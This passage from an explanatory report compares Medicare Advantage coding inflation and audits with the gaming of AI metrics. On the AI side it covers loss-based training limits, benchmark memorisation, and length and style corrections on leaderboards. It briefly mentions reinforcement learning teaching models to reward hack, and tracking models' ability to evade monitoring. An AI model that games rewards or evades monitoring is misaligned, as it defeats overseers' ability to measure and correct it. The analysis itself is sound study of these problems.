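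Comparing losses between companies is difficult for two reasons. First, Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 30 for both. If one model divides the passage into 25 tokens, its loss per token is 1.2. If the other uses 40, its loss is 0.75, and it looks much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this. Second, each company measures loss on its own private code, and one company's code may be more predictable. Dividing by characters would not correct for that difference.

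Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of text. A developer near the limit would have no reason to make its model memorize the text, since that would lower the loss. The developer would instead want to keep similar text out of pretraining and teach the material later.

### Making the number worse

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that developers can manipulate the loss. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a company could, at almost no cost, adjust its training so that the loss gets worse but the model doesn't.

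Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

A developer could do this less obviously by altering a model to move 5% of its probability at every step to nonsense tokens. The change would multiply the probability of each right token by 0.95 and raise the loss by −ln 0.95, or about 0.051, whatever the text. That is about four months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate. The order of the model's sensible guesses would stay the same, and the developer could filter out the nonsense before anyone used the model.

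Competent auditors could probably catch this trick. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model a short extra round of training to bring out hidden ability. Other cases would be harder to judge. A company might have good technical reasons to start training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to change how they split up text. If the models' loss then rose, an auditor might be unable to tell whether this was gaming.

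### Moving progress to where nobody counts it

Even an honest measurement of loss would leave out post-training, which is reinforcement learning and the other training that follows pretraining. Kaplan's main evidence is a set of OpenAI models that have almost the same loss but very different abilities. The table combines Kaplan's figures with scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Some of Kaplan's figures are as reported in 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026).

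| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

Epoch AI's scores are close to Anthropic's, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's testing. A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model, without any manipulation by OpenAI.

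OpenAI's longer record shows the same thing. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss. Over that time, the score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 152. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have had little effect on OpenAI until 2026, when its pretraining began to improve quickly.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress such a limit would leave untouched. The study used 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model on text newer than its training data, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a simple equation:

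$$\text{index score} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{release date}$$

The coefficient $c$, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so $c$ was 52% of that total, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The type of text made little difference, which partly answers the objection that OpenAI's curve reflects a growing emphasis on code.

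Ivanov doubts that the figure would hold for closed models under an actual limit, and it could be too high or too low. None of these developers was working under a limit. A company that couldn't improve pretraining would move staff and computing power to post-training, as the multitask model in section 2 predicts, and progress there might speed up. But post-training might also run into diminishing returns without better base models. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

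Kaplan's remaining objection is that this shift could itself be "a more dangerous path", because reinforcement learning can teach a model to reward hack (see section 6). According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Companies barred from improving pretraining would probably rely more on such environments. The concern is reasonable, but it is a prediction about a rule that nobody has adopted, and companies are already expanding reinforcement learning without one.

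Companies could also keep improving their pretraining methods without using them. Lorica (2026) mentions this risk in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and Larsen and colleagues examine it in more detail. If the limit were later lifted, or one company broke it, the unused improvements could bring a sudden jump in ability. A thief could also use them at once. Measuring finished models can't detect methods that no one has yet applied, so Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on pretraining methods.

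They still support a limit on perplexity, even by itself, if a reasonable third party enforces it. They expect people to notice the worst manipulation, and the rule could then be improved. They think progress outside pretraining makes the limit incomplete but not harmful. A delay is worth having unless the later jump does more damage than the extra time prevents. Pachocki had also proposed using "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning counts against a limit on loss alone.

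Kaplan wants developers to track three more things: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would register progress from reinforcement learning. But a company could lower its results on the first two through weak elicitation. This is much less of a problem for loss, because an evaluator calculates it directly from the model's predictions. Anthropic had reported that the third, AI's effect on the speed of research, was "not yet" a factor of 2.

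## Correcting inflated scores by formula

An evaluator that expects inflated scores can correct them by formula, without checking individual answers or diagnoses. It can take the same percentage off every score, stop counting the features that are easiest to inflate, or estimate how much one feature, such as answer length, adds to a score and subtract that amount. Medicare has made a uniform cut since 2010 and has changed its list of diagnoses several times. AI leaderboards have mostly adjusted for length and style.

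### The same cut for every insurer

CMS cut private insurers' risk scores by 3.41% a year from 2010 to 2013. Congress then set a minimum cut of about 4.9% for 2014, which rose to 5.9% by 2018. CMS may make a larger cut but has applied only the minimum since.

In MedPAC's projection for 2026, the cut reduces the excess in private insurers' scores from 10% to about 4% (see section 3):

$$1.10 \times (1 - 0.059) = 1.10 \times 0.941 \approx 1.04$$

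Removing the remainder, which will cost Medicare about $22 billion, would take a cut of 9.3%, according to MedPAC. (The figure is below 10% because the cut applies to the higher, inflated score.)

Even a cut of the right average size would be wrong for most insurers, because their scores can exceed traditional Medicare's by different amounts. One insurer's scores might be 3% higher and another's 25% higher.

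| Score before the cut | After a 5.9% cut | After a 9.3% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.13 |

The current cut leaves the first insurer underpaid by 3% and the second overpaid by 18%. The larger cut would make the national average more accurate but increase the first insurer's underpayment.

The real spread is about as wide. In 2024 the ten largest organisations, which cover 81% of private-plan members, had scores ranging from about 8% below traditional Medicare's to about 20% above. About half of all the organisations MedPAC examined lost money through the cut because their scores were inflated by less than the cut assumes.

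Insurers that inflate their scores can also use the extra money to attract members. MedPAC gives an example of three plans whose identical patients each cost $900 a month to treat. The first plan has a risk score of 0.97 and gets $15 a month per member for extra benefits, such as dental care. The second raises its score to 1.03 by recording more diagnoses and gets $52. The third keeps its score at 0.97 but earns a bonus for having the top quality rating, and gets $49. In this example, inflating the score pays more than improving the care.

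A uniform cut barely reduces the incentive to inflate scores. A diagnosis that would have brought in $3,600 a year still brings in $3,388 after the cut. In the terms of section 2, the cut slightly lowers the reward $w$ but leaves the ease of preparation $k$ unchanged, so inflation's share of the score stays the same.

In a letter to CMS published by Brookings (2026), the economist Matthew Fiedler agrees that a cut fitted to each insurer would be better but thinks it would be difficult to design. He still favours a larger uniform cut, because a cut below the average inflation only makes payments less accurate on average. Others asked CMS for a tiered cut that would take more from the insurers that inflate most. CMS kept the uniform 5.9% cut in its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), saying its own analysis had found that sufficient.

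A tailored cut would weaken the incentive, since an insurer that recorded more diagnoses would face a larger cut. But CMS would need a reliable estimate of each insurer's inflation. MedPAC's method assumes that demographically similar groups are equally healthy on average (see section 3), which is more reasonable for millions of people than for one insurer, whose patients may really be sicker. MedPAC would first remove some of the causes of inflation, for example by ignoring diagnoses from health risk assessments, and then apply a uniform or tiered cut to whatever inflation remained.

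### A discount on benchmark scores

Medicare pays more for higher scores, so cutting scores saves money even if the cut is unfair. But leaderboard readers mostly care about the ranking, which a uniform discount leaves unchanged, as it did for developers A and B in section 2.

A discount could still help someone who compares a score with a fixed standard, such as a hospital that will buy a system only if it answers 90% of medical questions correctly. But a percentage has the wrong shape for memorised answers. If a model has memorised a share $c$ of the questions and answers a share $a$ of the others correctly, its score is

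$$S = c + (1-c)\,a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{S-c}{1-c}.$$

A model that could answer half of the questions without memorisation scores 55% after memorising 10% of them, and one that could answer 90% scores 91%. Memorisation therefore adds 5 points to the weaker model's score and only 1 to the stronger one's. Cutting every score by 5% would remove about 2.8 points from the weaker model's score and 4.6 from the stronger one's.

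The formula for $a$ corrects both scores exactly, but the evaluator has to know $c$ for each model, and outsiders rarely do. With a discount based on the average, a developer would gain nothing by carefully removing test questions from its training data.

### New weights for diagnoses

CMS can also change which diagnoses earn money. Its latest set of weights, V28, determined a third of each risk score in 2024, two thirds in 2025 and all of it in 2026. For V28, CMS removed or limited diagnoses that private insurers recorded much more often than doctors in traditional Medicare did.

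The fifth of private contracts with the highest coding intensity recorded angina, a type of chest pain linked to heart disease, about 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare, and CMS stopped paying insurers for that diagnosis. Private insurers also recorded diabetes without complications less often than traditional Medicare, and diabetes with complications far more often. CMS gave all three grades of diabetes the same weight, so an insurer no longer earns more by recording a more severe grade.

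MedPAC calculated 2024 scores under both sets of weights. Coding intensity was about 18% under the old weights and 9% under V28, a difference of 8.8 points before rounding. Each third of the phase-in should therefore lower it by about 2.9 points.

V28 also did more than a uniform cut to narrow the gap between insurers:

| Insurer's coding intensity under the old weights | Average change under V28, in percentage points |
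|---|---|
| −10% to 0% | −1.6 |
| 0% to 5% | −7.9 |
| 5% to 10% | −5.0 |
| 10% to 15% | −5.5 |
| 15% to 20% | −8.5 |
| 20% to 25% | −11.5 |
| Above 25% | −23.3 |

The correction was still uneven. Three insurers had almost the same coding intensity under the old weights, between 14.5% and 14.9%. Under V28 they had 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8%, presumably because they had relied on different diagnoses. Removing a diagnosis also discards real information, because a patient with angina, for example, may still cost more to treat. An insurer with many such patients may now receive too little for them.

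The main argument against new weights is that insurers will adapt their coding to them. An earlier revision, which CMS phased in from 2014 to 2016, lowered coding intensity by about 2.5 points, but MedPAC found that coding intensity grew faster than usual between 2014 and 2015. MedPAC expected the same after V28 and predicted that the new weights would lower coding intensity by only 6.9 points in 2024. The actual reduction was 8.8 points, so there is no sign that insurers adapted that quickly.

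It is too early to rule out a rebound in scores. Payments in 2024 depended on diagnoses from 2023, when insurers had barely seen the new weights, and two thirds of each score still came from the old ones. MedPAC's projection for 2026 does not explicitly account for insurers adapting. Under the old weights, coding intensity grew by about 1.6 points a year from 2019 to 2023 and by 0.7 points the following year. Insurers would need between five and six years to make up the 8.8 points they lost at the faster rate, and more than 12 years at the slower one.

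### Excluding unlinked chart reviews

From 2027, CMS will ignore most diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews, the searches of old medical records that insurers don't tie to a recorded visit (see section 3). It will still accept them for patients who switched private insurers the year before, because the new insurer may be unable to link the diagnoses to the old insurer's records. In its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), CMS predicts that the rule will lower payments by 1.53%, compared with 1.78% without the exception.

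Fiedler expects a smaller effect because insurers may recapture many of the lost diagnoses. They can link an unlinked chart review to a visit, or ask a doctor to record the condition at the patient's next visit. Fewer than 0.1% of private-plan members have an unlinked chart review but no recorded visit in the same year, and some insurers already link nearly all their reviews.

CMS could not match about 85% of the 88.8 million unlinked reviews submitted in 2023 to a recorded visit by the same patient to the same billing provider within three days. This figure and Fiedler's can both be right, because Fiedler's covers any visit in the whole year. Many of these diagnoses may have no matching visit on record now, but nearly all the patients see someone who could record the diagnosis later.

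Recapturing diagnoses would also cost insurers money, and they would pass some of that cost on to members and the government. Fiedler warns that the rule could do more harm than good if insurers recaptured enough diagnoses, whereas a larger uniform cut would reduce payments without that expense.

CMS had also planned to recalculate the weights from newer traditional Medicare records, using 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending instead of 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending. The new weights alone would have lowered private insurers' scores by 4.16%, mainly because doctors in traditional Medicare had begun recording more diagnoses. In section 3's example, the insurer was overpaid because doctors in traditional Medicare had recorded only half the cases of a condition. If they recorded all of them, recalculating the weights would end the overpayment.

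Many insurers and others objected. Some said they needed time to adjust to V28. Others argued that a surge in spending on skin substitutes, which are expensive wound coverings, had distorted the new weights. CMS recalculated the weights with prices for these products cut by 90% and found that private insurers' scores would have been another 0.1% lower on average. It dropped the recalculation anyway to give the market more stability, but conceded that a model becomes less accurate as it ages.

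The decision largely cancelled the reduction in coding intensity that Fiedler had expected. In his letter, he added up CMS's predictions for 2027, and the last column below repeats the sum with CMS's final figures.

| Effect on private insurers' scores in 2027 | Proposal | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| New weights and the yearly adjustment that keeps traditional Medicare's average at 1 | −3.32% | −1.12% |
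| Excluding unlinked chart reviews | −1.53% | −1.53% |
| Expected growth in scores | +2.45% | +2.50% |
| Total | −2.40% | −0.15% |

If scores start 4% too high, as MedPAC estimated for 2026, the proposal would have left them about 1.6% too high. The final decision leaves them about 3.9% too high, or about 5.4% if insurers recapture every excluded diagnosis. These estimates are rough because some of the expected growth comes from changes in the population. CMS now expects payments to rise by 2.48% in 2027, or more than $13 billion, compared with 0.09% under the proposal. Most of that difference comes from dropping the new weights.

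### Removing spoiled test items

An AI evaluator can delete test problems whose answers models have memorised. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's 500 problems without memorisation but has memorised the answers to 50 of them. It passes those 50 and 270 of the other 450, for a score of 64%. Deleting the 50 memorised problems lowers its score to 60%.

This works only if the evaluator can identify the memorised problems without relying on the model's success. An evaluator might delete 30 very hard problems because a new model's success on them looks suspicious. If the model had solved them without having memorised them, the deletion would wrongly lower its score from 60% on the full test to 57.4%. CMS has an easier task because it can compare how often private insurers and traditional Medicare record each diagnosis. The evaluator could compare the model with older ones that never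 saw the problems, but older models may fail just because they are weaker.

Chatbot Arena regularly removes votes that could distort its rankings. Its filter for repeated prompts (see section 5) reduces how much a developer can gain by preparing for common prompts. Arena also drops votes from conversations where a user tried to find out which model was answering. These votes make up less than 4% of the total. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

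Changing a measure can also create a new way to game it. In October 2026, Arena stopped scoring AI agents on how many turns they took to recover from a failed computer command and began scoring them on the share of their commands that failed. A developer could lower a model's failure rate by training it to run many trivial commands that always succeed. There is no evidence that anyone has done this.

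### Adjusting for length

AlpacaEval (see section 5) compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, and its judge model tends to prefer longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted this equation to the judge's verdicts:

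$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to the baseline $b$. The first term is the general difference between the two models. In the second term, $\ell$ is the length of an answer, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences in length, and $\phi_m$ is the strength of the length effect for model $m$. Because tanh levels off, an answer that is already much longer gains little by getting longer still. The last term accounts for instructions that suit one model better than the other.

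To correct the score, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. Suppose the length term adds 0.4 for a typical instruction and the other terms add up to −0.4. The model's win rate is 50% with the length term and about 40% without it.

The researchers tested the correction by asking models to be either concise or as detailed as possible.

| Model | Original win rate, concise | Original, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
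|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |

The correction removed most of the effect for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points from a request for detail, compared with 15 before the correction. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since a detailed answer can contain useful information that a concise one lacks.

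The correction also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel wrote answers more than twice as long and fell eight places. Open models trained on human preferences fell the most. Dubois and colleagues thought this was consistent with developers exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers, but those developers may also have been aiming for the thorough answers that people like.

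After the correction, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the correction isolates quality, because Arena's voters also prefer longer responses.

Developers could exploit the correction itself. The researchers took GPT-4's answers and cut each one to a few characters unless it was much better than the baseline's answer and about as long. The shortened answers lost nearly every comparison, so the regression attributed the losses to length. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

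A less extreme method also worked. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to write to a requested length. Changing only the requested length moved the model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena adopted a similar correction in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the leaderboard, added style to the formula that turns votes into ratings (see section 5):

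$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{1-P(i \text{ beats } j)} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k, \qquad z_k = \text{normalised}\left(\frac{f_{k,i}-f_{k,j}}{f_{k,i}+f_{k,j}}\right)$$

The features $f_k$ are an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Dividing by the sum makes the differences proportional, so a difference of 20 tokens counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the strengths $\beta$ and the style effects $\gamma$ together, and the corrected ranking uses only the strengths.

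Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means measuring each feature in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer has a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. A model whose answers are always that much longer would gain about 43 rating points. When length was left out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

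| Model | Rank, all prompts | After style control | Rank, hard prompts | After style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had ranked level with some much larger ones, which puzzled many users. Style explains part of their ranking, but ChatGPT's latest model ranked first with or without the correction for style.

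Style still affected rankings a year later. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard on which users compare answers during their own conversations. Correcting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. Correcting for length alone was enough to put Gemini fourth.

### When style is part of the quality

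A regression can show that longer answers win more often, but not why. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one explains its reasoning. Its answers are one standard deviation longer, and users prefer them 56% of the time because the explanations help. With the coefficient of 0.249, style control would attribute the whole advantage to length and give the models equal ratings. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives a similar example, in which reasoning step by step makes an answer both longer and better.

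Loading time is harder to correct for. Scale AI found that users favoured slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. When it corrected for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second place to seventh. But reasoning takes time, and the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts. The correction may therefore have removed some of the real benefit of reasoning as well as the users' bias towards slow answers.

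A correction for tone can't distinguish a tone used to win votes from one the user asked for. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and five levels of tone to the regression, and used a language model to classify each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them.

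An experiment could separate these effects better than past votes can. An evaluator could show each user, at random, either the original answer or the same answer without its headings or enthusiasm. LMSYS planned randomised trials of this kind. Length would be harder to test this way, since shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

Correcting for length leaves the judge's other preferences in place, and even a perfect style correction wouldn't turn preferences into a measure of accuracy. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that judge models' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model had been trained to behave.

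### Why corrections wear off

Evaluators fit a correction to scores that developers earned before they knew about the correction. Once it is public, the most effective way to raise a score changes. Suppose developers can win votes with longer answers or a warmer tone, and each unit of effort on either adds 3 rating points. A developer with 10 units puts 5 into each and gains 30 points. The evaluator then corrects fully for length. The correction removes 15 of the 30 points when applied to the old votes, so it looks quite successful.

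But longer answers no longer raise the rating, so the developer puts all 10 units into tone and gains 30 points again, and the correction removes nothing. It would keep working if improving tone took steadily more effort or required different staff, because the developer couldn't simply shift all its effort to tone. How quickly a correction stops working therefore depends on how easily developers can switch to a feature it leaves out.

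Arena's history fits this pattern. In 2024, Arena introduced style control, which corrected scores for length and formatting. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta tuned for voters in 2025 (see section 5) also stood out for its emotional tone. When Arena corrected for emoji and tone as well, that model and Grok-3 fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. This doesn't prove the pattern, because Meta may have chosen the tone for reasons unrelated to style control.

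The relationship between a corrected feature and answer quality can also change. Dubois and colleagues warn that a feature such as length may predict preferences less well once developers optimise against the metric. If length no longer raises scores, developers will cut the padding and keep answers long only where the extra material helps. Long answers will then be better on average than before, and a correction based on the old ones will penalise useful content. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that relationships in past data may not hold after a change in policy.

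Refitting the regression on new votes would update the penalty for length, but it wouldn't reveal a feature that nobody had thought to include. Medicare's uniform cut has stayed at 5.9% since 2018, while MedPAC's estimate of the overpayment remaining after the cut rose from $7 billion that year to $38 billion in 2023. Both enrolment and coding intensity grew over that period.

Corrections last longer when developers can't control the feature being corrected for. Arena, for example, corrects for users' preference for the answer on the left (see section 5). A developer can't choose which side its model's answer appears on, so it can't exploit the correction. Position also has nothing to do with quality, so the correction doesn't take away credit that an answer deserves.

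## Auditing what was reported

An audit, unlike a correction formula, checks individual scored items against the underlying evidence. Medicare's auditors check diagnoses against patients' medical records. An auditor of an AI system can read the record of what the model did during a test, check the test's answer key, or look at the developer's internal data.

### How Medicare audits a diagnosis

CMS checks private insurers' diagnoses through Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audits. Ferraina (2026), in *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits*, a memo from CMS to insurers, gives most of the current procedure:

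1. CMS chooses an insurer's contract and a payment year, then samples between 35 and 200 patients, depending mainly on the size of the contract.
2. The insurer has five months to collect records from doctors and hospitals. It can submit up to two for each diagnosis group under audit.
3. Certified coders read the records. One valid record is enough to support a diagnosis. If there is none, CMS recalculates the patient's risk score without it.
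4. CMS recovers the difference, either for the sampled patients alone or for the larger group they represent.

CMS plans to give its coders an AI tool, but humans will make every coding decision that could lead to a repayment.

These audits check paperwork, so they can't establish whether a patient is ill. A heart failure diagnosis fails the audit if the doctor's notes are missing, even if the patient has the disease. Accurate extra diagnoses pass, including those from insurers' home visits (see section 3), so even a perfect audit program would leave much of coding intensity in place.

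### Extrapolating from the sample

If an insurer has 50,000 patients and 10% of them have a false diagnosis worth $3,000 a year, Medicare overpays it by $15 million a year. An audit of 200 randomly chosen patients will find about 20 of the false diagnoses. If CMS recovers only the money for those 20, the insurer returns $60,000 and keeps 99.6% of the overpayment.

Extrapolation applies the sample's result to everyone it represents. The sampled patients' average overpayment is $300, so the estimate for the whole contract is

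$$\frac{60{,}000}{200} \times 50{,}000 = 15{,}000{,}000.$$

With only 200 patients in the sample, chance could put the estimate anywhere from about $9 million to $21 million. An auditor can allow for this by demanding only the low end, which is still almost 150 times the errors found in the sample. RISE's *OIG audit* describes a real case. The health department's inspector general sampled 286 enrollee-years (one patient for one year) and estimated that Gateway Health Plan had received at least $4.3 million too much over two years.

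CMS has mostly recovered the small amounts found without extrapolation. The law firm Mintz (2025) reports that CMS once audited 37 contracts this way and identified $13.7 million, or about $370,000 per contract. Becker's *3 Medicare Advantage plans audited for $11.4M in overpayments* reports that the inspector general estimated overpayments of at least $6.4 million to a Michigan insurer for 2017 and 2018. The inspector general asked for only the $3.4 million from 2018, because the rules at the time didn't allow CMS to demand extrapolated repayments for earlier years.

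The sample also has to match the group it represents. For payment year 2020, CMS samples only from the quarter of eligible patients its models rank as most likely to have caused overpayments, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026). This finds more errors per record, but CMS can't apply the resulting error rate to everyone else. If the riskiest 12,500 patients in the example have an error rate of 25%, extrapolating to those patients gives $9.4 million. Applying 25% to all 50,000 would give $37.5 million, two and a half times the true overpayment.

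Even full repayment doesn't penalize an insurer for overcharging. If CMS audited one contract in ten, an insurer that overcharged by $15 million would repay an average of $1.5 million with extrapolation and $6,000 without it. CMS said in 2025 that it would audit every eligible contract, which together with extrapolation would remove most of the expected gain.

But the audits are years behind. Ferraina's memo cites federal estimates that unsupported diagnoses cost about $17 billion a year, yet the last significant recovery was for payment year 2007. Audits for 2011 to 2013 found that CMS had overpaid by 5% to 8%, and in January 2026 the agency was only about to start collecting. If an insurer can earn 5% a year, a dollar it repays 13 years late without interest costs it about 53 cents. CMS didn't answer when Healthcare Dive asked whether it had hired the extra audit staff it promised.

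### An allowance for traditional Medicare's errors

In 2012 CMS promised insurers a fee-for-service adjuster, an allowance that would reduce any extrapolated repayment. Avalere Health's *Overview and Implications of CMS's Proposed Changes to MA RADV* (2022) attributes this to the different standards of evidence behind audits and payment weights. An audit requires a medical record, but CMS calculates the weights from diagnoses on traditional Medicare's bills, and some of those diagnoses would also fail an audit.

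Imagine 100 patients in traditional Medicare whose bills list the same condition. Ninety have it and cost an extra $3,000 each, while the other ten have it listed by mistake and cost nothing extra. CMS sets the weight at the average extra cost, $2,700. A private insurer with the same mix of patients receives $270,000, which covers the extra cost of its 90 real cases. If an audit then takes back $2,700 for each of the ten errors, the insurer is left with $243,000, which is 10% too little. Insurers conclude that they should repay only for errors above the rate in traditional Medicare.

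The arithmetic is right, but traditional Medicare's records also leave out many real conditions, which leads CMS to overpay an insurer whose records are complete (Section 3). If CMS made an allowance only for false diagnoses, it would correct the error that costs insurers money but would still overpay them because of the omissions. Determining which effect is larger requires data.

CMS had begun to collect such data. In 2018 it proposed to drop the allowance, partly because of its own study. Its 2023 final rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Policy and Technical Changes*, permitted extrapolation from payment year 2018 onward without the allowance. Mondaq's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* explains that CMS had by then abandoned the study and switched to legal arguments. The law requires "actuarial equivalence": roughly, that Medicare should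 pay a private plan what the same patients would be expected to cost in traditional Medicare. CMS now argued that this requirement applied when it set the weights but not when it audited diagnoses.

### The 2025 ruling and the new proposal

Humana sued, and on September 25, 2025 a federal court in Texas vacated the rule. Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS's 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* (2025) explains that the decision was about procedure. The judge found that CMS's final reasons were not a "logical outgrowth" of those it had proposed in 2018, so the public had no proper chance to comment on them. The government argued that the mistake was harmless because its reading of the law was the best one. The judge disagreed, partly because insurers had relied on the old policy for years and might now face very large bills. The court did not decide whether CMS may drop the allowance.

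The government appealed on November 21, 2025. Georgetown Law's record of the case, which runs to late May 2026, lists no decision. The last filing listed is a brief from the lobby group America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP) (2026) and others, which repeats the argument about public comment. CMS designed its audits for payment year 2020 so that it could extrapolate from them, but in March 2026 it said it had not decided whether to do so. The actuarial firm Milliman notes that insurers must keep their records for at least ten years, so CMS has some time to decide.

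On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed changes to the audits as part of a larger package against fraud, and it is taking comments until January 19, 2027. It expects the changes to bring in about $9 billion per payment year (EconoTimes, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*, 2026). CMS's estimate for the whole package is $90 billion over a decade (Vaidya, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*, 2026), so the audits may account for most of it.

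A total of $9 billion is hardly possible without extrapolation. If CMS sampled 200 patients from each of 1,000 contracts and found errors at the rate in the example above, the sampled errors would be worth $60 million. Investors seem to have noticed, as Humana's shares fell by 13% and UnitedHealth's by 10% two days after the proposal. These figures are from EconoTimes' *UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS Shares Fall After CMS Audit Proposal* (2026), which took them from a promotional news release.

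### What auditors and prosecutors have found

Targeted audits can find extremely high error rates. In 2026 the inspector general examined diagnoses of acute stroke that had no matching hospital record, which is suspicious because people with acute strokes normally go to hospital. Medicare Rights Center's *Federal Watchdog Agency Finds Medicare Advantage Overpayments for Unsupported Diagnoses* (2026) reports that the auditors sampled 97 of 240,401 patients and found no support for the diagnosis in any of their records. Mondaq's *OIG Focuses on Prevention in New Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Report* puts the estimated net overpayment at $462 million for 2021. The auditors chose this group because they expected errors, so the 100% error rate can't be generalized to other diagnoses.

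In a review for UnitedHealth, by contrast, the consulting firm FTI found that medical records supported 97% of the diagnoses it checked from the company's home visits. According to Becker's *UnitedHealth*, FTI could not validate 17 diagnoses from the record of the visit alone. UnitedHealth then searched the patients' wider histories, and FTI accepted 12 of the 17. That may be fair, since a genuine illness often appears elsewhere in a patient's records, but it gave the company paying for the review a second chance to find evidence. The two results can't show which kind of auditor is more accurate, because the other audit examined unusually suspicious stroke codes and this one examined diagnoses from home visits.

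Prosecutors can demand much more than auditors. Under the False Claims Act, the government can seek three times its losses from a company that knowingly submitted false claims. In August 2026 The Villages Health, a group of clinics in Florida, agreed to pay $542 million to settle the Justice Department's allegation that it made up diagnosis codes from 2020 to 2024 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*). Humana bought the group in 2025, after the alleged conduct. The settlement is about 40 times the overpayments CMS identified in its audits of 37 contracts.

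An inspector general's finding is only a recommendation. In 2026, HHS OIG still listed a $6.4 million refund recommended in a 2021 audit as not implemented.

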